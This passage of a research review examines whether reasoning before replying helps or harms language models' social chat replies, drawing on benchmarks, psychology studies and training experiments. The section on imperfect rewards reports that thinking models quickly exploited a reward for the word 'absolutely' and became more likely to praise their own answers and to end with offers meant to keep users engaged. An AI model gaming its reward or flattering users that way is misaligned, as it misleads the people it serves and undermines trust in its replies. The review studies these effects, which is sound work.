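Only the two gains on emotion and the 35B model's loss on intent exceed the margin. The last row is based on 200 pairs of replies and has a margin of about 6 points, so none of its changes is clear.

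Another study did not find this gain on emotion. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, tested Qwen3, an earlier generation, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of social reasoning, including EmoBench, which is about emotions. With thinking on, the 8B model's EmoBench score fell from 0.648 to 0.592 and the 32B model's from 0.670 to 0.636, while the 4B model's hardly changed.

With thinking on, the average over all eight benchmarks rose slightly at every model size, by 0.010 to 0.031. The 8B model's rise is doubtful because its published scores on one benchmark with thinking off are identical to the 4B model's in every part, probably through a copying error. Without that benchmark, the 8B model's average is slightly lower with thinking on.

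Wu and colleagues also tested adding a CoT prompt to a model that has built-in reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.804 on EmoBench with an ordinary prompt and 0.723 with the CoT prompt. Its scores fell in all six question categories and on seven of the eight benchmarks. The published fractions imply about 600 EmoBench questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gemini-2.5-Pro was in a similar position in SI-Bench, where it had to follow a prescribed analysis on top of its own reasoning. But o3 may be unusual, because with the same kind of prompt GPT-5 lost only about 1.5 points on EmoBench and GPT-4o gained slightly. GPT-5's average over the eight benchmarks rose from 0.696 to 0.723, mostly because of a large gain on questions about white lies.

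Reasoning about multiple-choice questions may also work differently from reasoning about a message. Wu and colleagues counted how often reasoning traces mentioned the answer options. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B often mentioned them more than five times in the opening stage alone. Part of the reasoning therefore consists of comparing supplied answers, which a model doesn't have when it replies in a chat.

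### Written answers to less social tasks

*UniDial-EvalKit*, which mostly scores written answers, compares models with thinking on and off and allows enough tokens for thinking. With thinking on, Gemma-4-31B's average over seven dialogue benchmarks rose from 68.98 to 70.15, and Qwen-3.6-27B's rose from 65.33 to 66.31. Gemma improved on six of the seven benchmarks and Qwen on five, but both got worse at following instructions. The runs with thinking had a limit of 4,096 tokens per turn, while most of those without it had 1,024, so thinking wasn't quite the only difference.

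These dialogues are mainly about mathematics, code, memory and safety. Qwen gained the most on SafeDialBench, where users try to talk a model into unsafe answers over several turns, rising from 61.29 to 76.06. Thinking about whether a user is manipulating it can help a model on such a test without improving its ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench-101, the benchmark closest to general chat, scores changed by 0.02 points for Gemma and 1.53 for Qwen. Both already scored above 92, which left little room for thinking to help.

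Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models to simulate people in *OmniSimulator*. The models read a person's history on a short-video platform and predicted what that person would do next, such as liking a video or clicking on an advertisement. In the writing task, the models wrote a customer's next message in a conversation with customer service, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged how well it matched the real customer's intention, manner and knowledge.

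| | Average, thinking off → on | Written messages, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.25 → 22.00 | 34.63 → 26.23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.29 → 26.53 | 36.39 → 36.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.29 → 29.09 | 38.36 → 40.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.82 → 30.77 | 40.61 → 39.84 |

Thinking made little difference except in the smallest model, whose messages got much worse. Chen and colleagues read the traces and found generic justifications and shallow guesses, with the models rarely working out the person's state of mind. The scores measure resemblance, so an angry customer's message should sound angry. They don't measure whether thinking would make a model more pleasant to talk to.

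Chen and colleagues then trained the models to reason under five fixed headings, including the user's profile, their recent state and whether the current decision was deliberate or impulsive. This raised Qwen3-8B's score for written messages to 52.51, compared with 44.48 after training on free-form reasoning and 41.38 after training on the answers alone. Reasoning in five fixed parts therefore doesn't have to make messages worse, although SI-Bench's five-part format seemed to.

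For written messages, Chen and colleagues showed a teacher model what the customer had actually said and had it write reasoning that led there. The smaller models learned to use the form from this reasoning, which ended in something a person would say. An important difference is that the models in SI-Bench got the form without any examples of how to turn it into a good message.

### Human votes on thinking and non-thinking versions

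None of these comparisons is a blind test of which social reply people prefer, and nobody appears to have published one for a 2026 model. Of the tests that score written social replies, CharacterBench shows a loss on one quality, and turning thinking on barely changed the advice in JaleesBench.

Public chat leaderboards come closest to supplying human preferences. On LMArena, for example, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site has listed some models twice, with and without thinking. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

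1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes. Gemini-2.5-Pro's CoT win rate of 37.6% in SI-Bench would equal an 88-point deficit, which would be very noticeable on a leaderboard.

But an overall rating could easily hide a loss of that size in social conversation. Suppose 5% of prompts call for a social reply, and the thinking version wins 35% of the votes on those and 52% on everything else. Its total is

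0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 52% = 51.2%

so it would rank above the non-thinking version.

The share of social prompts is probably low because people bring these sites code, factual questions, writing tasks and puzzles, often to find out which model is cleverer. Even a visitor who wants comfort is talking to an assistant they have just met and may never use again. That leaves little relational context for a model to lose, compared with helping someone choose a message to a person they have been seeing for three weeks.

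A better use of such sites would be to count the votes between each model's thinking and non-thinking versions only in conversations about feelings and relationships. The analysis would still need to separate the effect of thinking from voters' taste for longer or more heavily formatted answers. There are also fewer such pairs among the newest models, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can't run with thinking off.

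### When users can see the thinking

Users of real products may also be influenced by seeing the reasoning, which blind tests hide. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. For one group, the chatbot first displayed "thinking" about empathy and emotional support for five seconds. A second group saw thinking about expertise and reliable knowledge, and a third saw none. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions for all three groups from the same prompt, so the displayed thinking was not meant to change the advice.

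It changed how people rated the chatbot all the same:

| | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Supportive thinking clearly raised emotional responsiveness, overall empathy and warmth compared with no thinking. Expert thinking clearly raised only understanding and trust. Ratings of competence and respect, and people's wish to use the chatbot again, didn't differ reliably between the groups.

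The groups with visible thinking also had to wait five seconds, and some participants took the pause as a sign of effort. The pause can't explain the whole effect, because the supportive-thinking and expert-thinking groups both had it, and supportive thinking still scored about 10 points higher on emotional responsiveness. That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

The displayed text was a short statement of good intentions written for the experiment, not a real reasoning trace. A real trace could have the opposite effect if it showed the model weighing up the user's motives and picking a tactic. Someone who has just been comforted might dislike reading the model's plan to "validate the feeling". Even the supportive statements put some people off, and one participant said the attempt at sympathy "felt fake".

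Visible thinking also let people notice a gap between the thinking and the reply. Some participants in both groups that saw the thinking were disappointed because they expected more personal or more thoughtful advice than the short, general suggestion they got. A plain reply that would have seemed acceptable by itself can disappoint a user who has seen the thinking. In SI-Bench, only annotators with separate scores for the trace and the reply could measure such a gap.

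## Similar losses in human judgement, instruction following and decision tasks

Psychologists have known for decades that thinking in words can make people worse at some tasks. More recently, researchers have found that language models can lose accuracy when they reason before following instructions, and that they can reason correctly about a decision and then make the wrong choice. Most of these tasks have right answers, which makes it easier to see what went wrong. But they don't involve conversation, so it is harder to know which of the causes could also make chat replies worse.

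### Describing a face and explaining a taste

In 1990, the psychologists Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a face can make it harder to recognise, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. According to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery, then half of them described the robber while the others listed US states and capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs, and those who had given a description were 25% worse at this than the others.

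Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a large scale in *Registered Replication Report*. People who described the robber straight after the video, before an unrelated filler task, were 4% less likely than the control group to pick the right face. Those who did the filler task first and described the robber 20 minutes after the video were 16% less likely. The effect therefore seems real but smaller than first reported, and it depends heavily on timing. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* also found the effect with different materials and in both age groups. But *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a person sometimes helps.

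According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research suggests that the description makes people focus on details, and that they are still doing so when they see the line-up. This would fit the timing result, because the later description was closer to the line-up. The description probably doesn't damage the memory itself.

Analysing their reasons can also change what people choose. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's.

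Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each loss. Analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria. For instance, someone who enjoyed a jam might rate it lower for being lumpy because lumpiness is easy to mention. Rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike, since most have some good points and some bad ones.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, because a student who prefers a brand that experts dislike isn't making a mistake. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people's attitudes may even be better informed after they think about their reasons. To argue that this does harm, they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. There also appears to be no direct replication of the jam study, so it is weaker evidence than the work on faces.

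### Using psychology to predict where CoT fails

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used findings like these to look for tasks on which CoT would make models worse. They expected this to happen if thinking in words makes people worse at the task and the reason also applies to models. They adapted six tasks from psychology, all of which met the first condition, and judged that three also met the second.

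One of those three tasks was artificial grammar learning. The model gets 15 strings that obey hidden rules about which letters can follow which, then has to classify a new string as obeying them or not. In the face recognition task, the model gets a picture of a face and has to pick the same person from five pictures of people who all fit the same description. In the third task, it learns labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has a unique colour, so the model can get every label right by learning which colour goes with which label.

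The remaining tasks were spotting a contradiction between two statements, judging how much water to put in a glass so that it would spill at the same angle as another, and choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. GPT-4o took all six:

| | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, accuracy | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Face recognition, accuracy | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Vehicle labels, passes through the list needed | 2.9 | 12.5 |
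| Contradictions (largest set), accuracy | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Water in tilted glasses, accuracy | 38% | 40% |
| Apartments (clearest choices), accuracy | 80% | 87% |

CoT clearly hurt performance on the first three tasks. It lowered grammar accuracy in seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested with both prompts. It also lowered face recognition accuracy in all six models tested, though one of those six drops could easily be due to chance. All three models that learned the vehicle labels needed more than twice as many passes with CoT.

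The study's best-known figure is a loss of 36.3 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview on the grammar task. The researchers couldn't turn off o1-preview's built-in reasoning, so they compared it with a different model, GPT-4o, answering directly. On a random subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% and o1-preview 57.7%. The subset also seems to have been easier for GPT-4o than the full set, where it scored 87.5%. The 23.1 points GPT-4o lost on the full set when it reasoned before answering are a better estimate of reasoning's effect on one model, and still a very large loss on a task where guessing gets 50%.

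On the other three tasks, the effects of CoT on models didn't match the effects of deliberation on people. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction, but CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 40 points. Liu and colleagues think this is because models can use formal logic, which most of the human participants didn't know. In the water-glass task, people do better when they imagine tilting the glass. Models have no experience of tilting one, and CoT made no clear difference. In the apartment task, people had to remember the features, while models had them all in context. CoT mostly helped there, although Llama 3.1 70B often failed to return an answer after reasoning.

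These explanations are sensible, but the second condition is open to interpretation. If CoT had helped with faces, one could have argued that models process images differently from people. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their adaptations of the last three tasks could have removed the effect.

Liu and colleagues checked whether psychology was better than chance at finding tasks where CoT fails by comparing their 50 results with 378 comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected. CoT failed more often and by larger amounts in Liu and colleagues' set. But their 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are far from 50 independent tests of the idea.

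### Is a chat reply like any of these tasks?

The vehicle task may be the most similar to conversation. With direct prompting, GPT-4o usually labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass. With CoT, it stayed at about eight out of ten, even though the correct labels were in its context throughout. Following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions would give the same score.

Many rules about conversation also have exceptions. "Acknowledge the feeling before suggesting anything" is good advice for most sad messages, but a friend who writes "You must be sick of me" after cancelling dinner may prefer a joke. A model could lose the relational context by reasoning its way to the rule and missing signs in the conversation that this message is an exception.

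People can often tell that a message sounds wrong without being able to explain why, just as they can recognise a well-formed string in the grammar task without knowing the rules. If a model has learned what sounds natural from many examples, a written analysis may replace that knowledge with something cruder. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on replies.

Verbal overshadowing itself is a poor match for chat, because a chat message already consists of words, whereas a face is hard to describe. Liu and colleagues note that in people, the effect didn't extend to a spoken statement, which is easy to put into words. The working-memory explanation also fits badly, since a model has the whole conversation in its context when it replies.

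None of the six tasks requires the model to write anything for another person, so the results can show that reasoning leads to a worse choice, but not that it makes good content sound stiff. If the loss in SI-Bench comes mainly from wording, these results do little to explain it.

Tests closer to social judgement give mixed results. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, apparently because it let the model reconsider a first reading that was too literal. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer thinking was associated with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, which are about what other people know or believe. The length itself seems to do some harm, because limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, though models may also think longer about harder questions.

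Huang and colleagues claim that their five-point form disturbed the expert's intuition, and the human evidence makes this more believable. Filling in a form about motives and strategies could make the expert focus on details, much as describing a robber does, and that focus could carry over into writing the reply. But the human studies tested recognition and preference, not writing, and the best-replicated effect is small to moderate, depending on timing.

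Even if the form did disturb the expert, the models' losses could have a different cause. A person could take a walk after filling in the form and come back to the message fresh, but a model has the whole form in its context while it writes the reply. If a break removed the loss in people, that would support the idea that a way of thinking carries over, but we would learn little from it about the models.

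### Following instructions after reasoning

A chat model usually has instructions about how to write as well as what to write about, such as keeping messages short or staying in character. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on two benchmarks to see whether CoT makes them worse at following instructions. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple rules that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words", and ComplexBench combines several rules that depend on each other.

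With CoT, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval and all did worse on ComplexBench. The size of the loss varied a lot:

| | IFEval, direct → CoT | ComplexBench, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 → 40.7 | 36.0 → 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 → 59.0 | 55.8 → 54.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 → 79.5 | 67.5 → 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 → 84.3 | 71.2 → 71.1 |

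Li and colleagues then read the cases where CoT changed the outcome. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added something seemingly helpful that broke one. For example, a model told to answer only in a foreign language might add an English translation.

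To find out why, they measured how much attention the model pays to the rules while it writes its answer. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let C be the set of tokens in the prompt that state the rules, and a(t, j) the weight on token j when the model writes token t. Constraint attention is the average weight on those tokens:

α(t) = (1/|C|) × Σ a(t, j), summed over j in C

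Li and colleagues compared the model's average attention to the rules while it wrote its answer, with and without CoT. Attention was usually lower with CoT, and the drop was larger on average when CoT had made the answer worse.

Some of this drop occurs even when nothing has gone wrong, because the trace adds more tokens to attend to. If a model spread its attention evenly, each token would get 1/100 of it after a 100-token prompt, but only 1/400 after a further 300 tokens of trace. The measure also doesn't count attention to rules repeated in the trace. If a model writes "no commas" in its trace and attends to that copy instead of the original, its constraint attention will fall even if it follows the rule perfectly.

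Comparing good and bad outcomes is more informative because both involve a trace, but the published comparison is for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions. If dilution by a long trace were the main problem, longer traces should have led to more broken rules.

They also tried letting the model reason only when it would help. They trained a classifier for each model to predict this, and it recovered much of the loss. But most of the models still scored slightly lower on IFEval than when they never reasoned. Asking each model whether to reason worked less well on IFEval, because the models often reasoned when they didn't need to.

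### Which instructions suffer

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using the same prompts for both. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement by 0.55 to 3.52 points. These drops are small partly because changes in opposite directions offset each other, with between 10% and 20% of prompts going from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

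Senthil Kumar divided the rules into groups. With thinking, compliance rose by 5.3 points on rules that require counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and fell by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, where one stray comma or capital letter means failure. This split is partly circular on Qwen3, because he put rules into the exact-form group on the basis that thinking had hurt compliance with them. He then applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models, which thinking didn't hurt overall. All four showed the same split, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points on coordination and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 points on exact form.

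Length explains much of the exact-form loss. The models wrote longer answers on average after thinking, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

These results suggest that thinking may help a chat model follow some instructions and hurt it on others. It might help the model keep a persona's facts consistent across a reply, such as that she grew up in Lisbon and hates the sea. It might make the model worse at following rules about exact form, such as never using capital letters. Thinking also tends to add material, which is a problem when a reply should be brief. For example, "Good luck tomorrow!" is weaker with an explanation of why preparation matters.

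Tone is harder to classify because IFEval has no rule such as "sound relaxed", which a program couldn't check. But one formal sentence can spoil a relaxed tone, so tone may behave more like an exact-form rule. *Thinking in Character* roughly fits this idea, since it found that reasoning improved memory and facts but lowered empathetic responsiveness.

However, forgetting style instructions can't explain SI-Bench's result. Only its CoT prompt told the models to write naturally, so forgetting that instruction would not make their replies worse than those from the direct prompt.

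Senthil Kumar also found something like a reasoning-answer gap. He used a model trained for search to score how relevant each trace was to the rule. For the rules about counting and coordination, relevance had almost no correlation with success (r ≈ 0.02). Average relevance was highest in cases where the model had passed without thinking but failed with it. The models apparently wrote about the rule and then broke it. But a relevant trace can still contain a mistake; for example, a model may discuss a 100-word limit and miscount the words.

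### Right reasoning and the wrong button

The clearest gap between reasoning and action comes from the multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player has several buttons that each give a random reward around their own unknown average. The player wants the largest total reward after a fixed number of presses, so they must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

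A standard solution, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common form, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. Suppose that after ten presses, red has an average of 0.5 from eight presses and blue has 0.3 from two. Red scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82. A green button that nobody has pressed has an infinite bonus, so UCB presses green.

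In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B play 64 such games of 50 presses each. They told it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted a press as optimal if the button had the highest score of all, and as greedy if it had the highest score only among buttons already tried, as blue does in the example.

The model correctly calculated which button was best 87% of the time. Even then, it chose the greedy button in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. The 58% may be a share of all presses, in which case the rate after a correct calculation would be about 67%. The study's introduction gives 64%. On any of these figures, the model usually worked out which button to press and then pressed a different one, which Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap.

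Reasoning still improved the models' actions, despite the gap between the two. In games with ten buttons, the models tried only about 25% of the buttons without CoT. With it, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. Some models in SI-Bench could also have a gap between reasoning and action and still act better with reasoning than without it.

The gap also seems fairly specific to exploration. When the researchers made sure that every button had been tried at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to UCB's performance. It could use the results from buttons already tried but tended not to try new ones. If chat models have a similar problem, a model might conclude in its reasoning trace that a playful reply is best, then still write the usual "I understand how you feel".

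### Knowing when asked

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied a related problem with science questions that have no valid answer. One asks how many club cards are in a deck after a player holding 561 of them returns 111, though a standard deck has only 13. They asked models either to answer each question or to judge whether something was wrong with it:

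| Share of faulty questions noticed | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |

The last column may overstate how well the models can recognise faulty questions. All 1,000 test questions were faulty, so a model that finds fault whenever prompted to would score very well. The comparison is also between two prompts, not between a reasoning trace and the answer that follows it.

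This result suggests that reasoning could help in conversation. A model that answers straight away may overlook something it could have noticed, such as sarcasm, and a prompt to check first could help. Ahn and colleagues propose training a model to decide whether to answer or object before it writes anything else. This short decision is closer to the concept tags in emotional support than to SI-Bench's form.

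Faulty reasoning can also lead a model to act wrongly. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that coordinates searches and other tools. With thinking on, it sometimes decided that it couldn't access an online document and, following that reasoning, gave up without searching for it.

### Where the comparison with a game breaks down

In the bandit task, a correct calculation determines the right action. If the model concludes in its trace that it should press green but then presses blue, it has failed to act on its reasoning. Researchers can see this without a rubric or a human expert for comparison.

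A plan for a chat message leaves much more open. "Turn down the call but stay friendly" could lead to thousands of different messages, some charming and some awful, so a model can follow a good plan and still write a bad reply. In the phone call from SI-Bench, the reply changed the subject, as the trace had planned. Unlike the bandit player, which did not act on its reasoning, this model may have followed its plan too closely.

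A model that ignores good plans needs to rely on them more, while one that carries them out clumsily needs to rely on them less or get better at wording. Annotators could tell these failures apart by marking whether each reply carries out its plan, then rating the reply without seeing the plan.

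## What happens when the reasoning is trained on the quality of the reply

Ordinary chat models learn from examples and ratings of finished replies. When a prompt makes such a model analyse a conversation first, the model writes its reply after a kind of text that rarely came before replies in its training. The reasoning may therefore make replies worse only because training never selected for reasoning that leads to good replies. If so, training that does select for it should remove the harm.

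### The training objective

Developers usually train chat models on human preferences in two stages. They first train a reward model, which reads a prompt x and a reply y and predicts how much people would like the reply, as a number r(y,x). Then they use reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that its replies earn a high average reward:

maximise E[r(y,x)], where the model draws y from p(y|x)

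E stands for the average over prompts and replies. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, keep this reward but make the model write a trace z before it replies:

maximise E[r(y,x)], where the model draws z from p(z|x), then y from p(y|x,z)

The reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning trace z, so a clever or well-organised trace raises the reward only if it leads to a better reply.

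The algorithm that worked best for them, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes four outputs for the message about the cancelled dinner, each an analysis followed by a reply, and the replies get rewards of 2, 3, 5 and 6. The average is 4, so the differences are −2, −1, +1 and +2. Training then makes the two better outputs more likely and the two worse ones less likely, including their reasoning traces. If "validate the feeling" usually comes before a stiff reply, the model will write it less often. Alternatively, the model can keep the analysis and learn to word the reply better.

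### Why the loss need not be permanent

In theory, a model that is free to ignore its trace should be able to do at least as well as a model without one. Let p*(y|x) be the best possible way of replying directly. A reasoning model could write any trace at all and then reply as if the trace weren't there, so that p(y|x,z) = p*(y|x) for every z. Its average reward on a prompt would be

Σ_z p(z|x) · Σ_y p*(y|x) · r(y,x) = Σ_y p*(y|x) · r(y,x)

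because the probabilities of the traces add up to 1. This is exactly what the direct model earns. The best reasoning model can't earn less, and it will earn more if some traces are useful.

A fixed format weakens this argument less than one might expect. SI-Bench's prompt requires the reply to match the technique named in the trace, so the model can't ignore its trace completely. But suppose the best policy for some message is to joke 70% of the time and ask a question 30% of the time. The model can still follow that policy by naming humour as its technique in 70% of its traces and a question in the rest. The rule hurts the replies only when a good reply uses none of the listed techniques, as a plain "Sleep well" might.

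Limited capacity is a more serious problem for the argument, which is about the best possible model. A real model uses the same weights to write traces and replies, and it has to learn to ignore distracting text in its context. A few hundred training steps may not bring it close to the best possible model.

The argument also guarantees only a higher reward, not a better reply. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, reasoning may just help a model flatter users.

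### Falling behind, then overtaking

*Thinking LLMs* (2024) was an early test of the idea on general requests to an assistant. Its method, Thought Preference Optimization, has the model write eight outputs for each request, each with a thought and a reply. A judge model sees only the replies. The best and worst replies, together with their thoughts, then become a pair from which the model learns to prefer the better output. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way for four rounds and trained a second copy on direct replies with the same judge and data. These are their win rates on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compares each reply with a reference reply and the score corrects for length:

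| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 24.9% | 37.6% | 41.1% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Thought first | 16.4% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 52.5% | 50.8% |

Asking the untrained model to think lowers its score by 8.5 points. After one round of training it is still behind, and after two it is ahead. We would expect this pattern if a model has to learn how to use its thoughts. The size of the final lead is uncertain. It is 4.1 points if we compare each method's best round, but 2.4 points after four rounds.

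The initial loss may also be due to shorter replies. On a set of training prompts, the untrained model's replies averaged 2,878 characters when it answered directly and 1,300 after this thought prompt. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but perhaps not fully for a difference this large.

The thoughts got shorter during training, by 30% with this prompt and 61% with a looser one, although the training did not reward short thoughts. Conversation was among the categories with the shortest thoughts. Perhaps chatty replies needed little reasoning, and the model learned to keep it short.

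### Models that differ only in whether they think

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a larger comparison. For each model they trained to think, they trained a matching model the same way but without reasoning traces. Some models went straight into reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests. Others first learned from about 6,000 examples, each containing a plan and a reply written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The non-thinking models learned from the same replies without the plans.

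The scores below are averages over three chat benchmarks in which other models judge the replies. One benchmark, WildBench, has scores from −100 to 100, so the averages can be negative.

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | −28.4 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | −19.8 | −20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward training | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward training | 23.5 | 29.0 |
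| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, examples only | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, examples only | 17.1 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, examples and reward training | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, examples and reward training | 31.8 | 39.2 |

The losses in the top two rows are tiny, and these base models had barely learned to chat, so they are weak evidence that prompted thinking does harm. A test on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is more convincing. Prompting it to plan its response first lowered its AlpacaEval score from 42.0 to 21.8 and its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5.

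After reward training, the thinking models lead by 5.5 to 8.2 points in the table. They also lead slightly after learning from examples alone, so a model may not need feedback on its own traces to benefit from them. Learning from plans and replies that the same writer produced together may be enough.

Thinking doesn't improve every score. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from examples and then from rewards, it scored 80.9 on creative writing with thinking and 84.2 without, and thinking also made it slightly worse on one of the three chat benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow simple rules such as avoiding commas, thinking lowered the score in three of the four models trained this way. Bhaskar and colleagues think that a reward model built on general preferences can't reliably detect whether a reply obeys such rules. If so, training on its scores can't reliably teach a model to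 use its reasoning to follow them.

Most requests in these benchmarks are also for things like travel advice, emails and essay outlines. Analysis of the traces suggests that the best model learned to list a request's constraints, group ideas by theme and revise its plan. These habits suit a task like writing a meal plan, but they would do little to improve a reply to "You must be sick of me."

In a blind test on 50 WildBench prompts, human raters, apparently the researchers themselves, preferred the replies of the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B to those of its non-thinking counterpart by 62% to 38%. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the result is only just compatible with no preference.

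### Reasoning trained for something else

If selection matters, reasoning trained for mathematics shouldn't help much with chat. Bhaskar and colleagues tested four published models whose reasoning was trained mainly on mathematics. These models averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 over the chat benchmarks and creative writing, while the four models trained on examples and then on rewards for replies averaged between 42.4 and 54.1. However, the two groups differ in much besides their rewards.

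A better test starts from one model, the Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to think from examples, and changes only the prompts and rewards in the next stage. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 29.7 to 52.3 after training on chat, and to 39.0 after training on an equal mixture of chat and mathematics. After training on mathematics alone, it fell slightly to 28.5, still above the matching non-thinking model's 25.3. Training the reasoning on mathematics therefore did little harm to chat, at least in a model that had already seen examples of how to plan a reply.

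When the reward model scored the trace and reply together, the thinking model's average over all seven main benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. The reward model had been trained on replies, so it was probably bad at scoring plans. But the result also fits SI-Bench's thought-action gap, which could widen if a model were trained to write analyses that look good.

### Rewards that reasoning can exploit

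An imperfect reward may do more harm to a thinking model than to a non-thinking one. Bhaskar and colleagues gave replies extra reward for containing the word "absolutely", then measured how quickly one model of each kind learned to use it. After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's replies and 19% of the non-thinking model's. By step 100, both used it in almost every reply. With the ordinary reward, thinking models added fewer bullet points than non-thinking ones but became more likely to praise their own answers and to end with an offer meant to keep the user engaged.

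In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show how much the choice of reward matters in everyday conversation. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on DailyDialog to write the next line of a conversation, with and without thinking, using two kinds of training signal. One was a judge model's score for how closely a reply matched the meaning of the real human line and how much of that line's information it contained. The other was the probability the model being trained gave to the real line.

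Without thinking, the probability signal amounts to ordinary training on human replies. With thinking, the objective is

maximise E[log p(y*|x,z)], where the model draws z from p(z|x)

Here y* is what the person actually said. Training makes y* more likely after each trace, and it favours the traces after which y* was already most likely. It rewards a trace that explains the speaker's feelings well only if the trace helps predict y*.

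Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the real human lines, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate one:

| | Log-probability of the human line | Win rate against the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge's score, no thinking | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, thinking | −10.2 | 0% |
| Human lines, no thinking | −1.72 | 47.25% |
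| Human lines, thinking | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Both models trained on the judge's score learned to write long, fussy replies full of affirmations, and neither ever won a comparison. The thinking model scored higher with the judge (about 1.8 out of 2, against 1.4), but its predictions of real speech got much worse. When the training target was human lines instead, the thinking model did slightly better than the other model.

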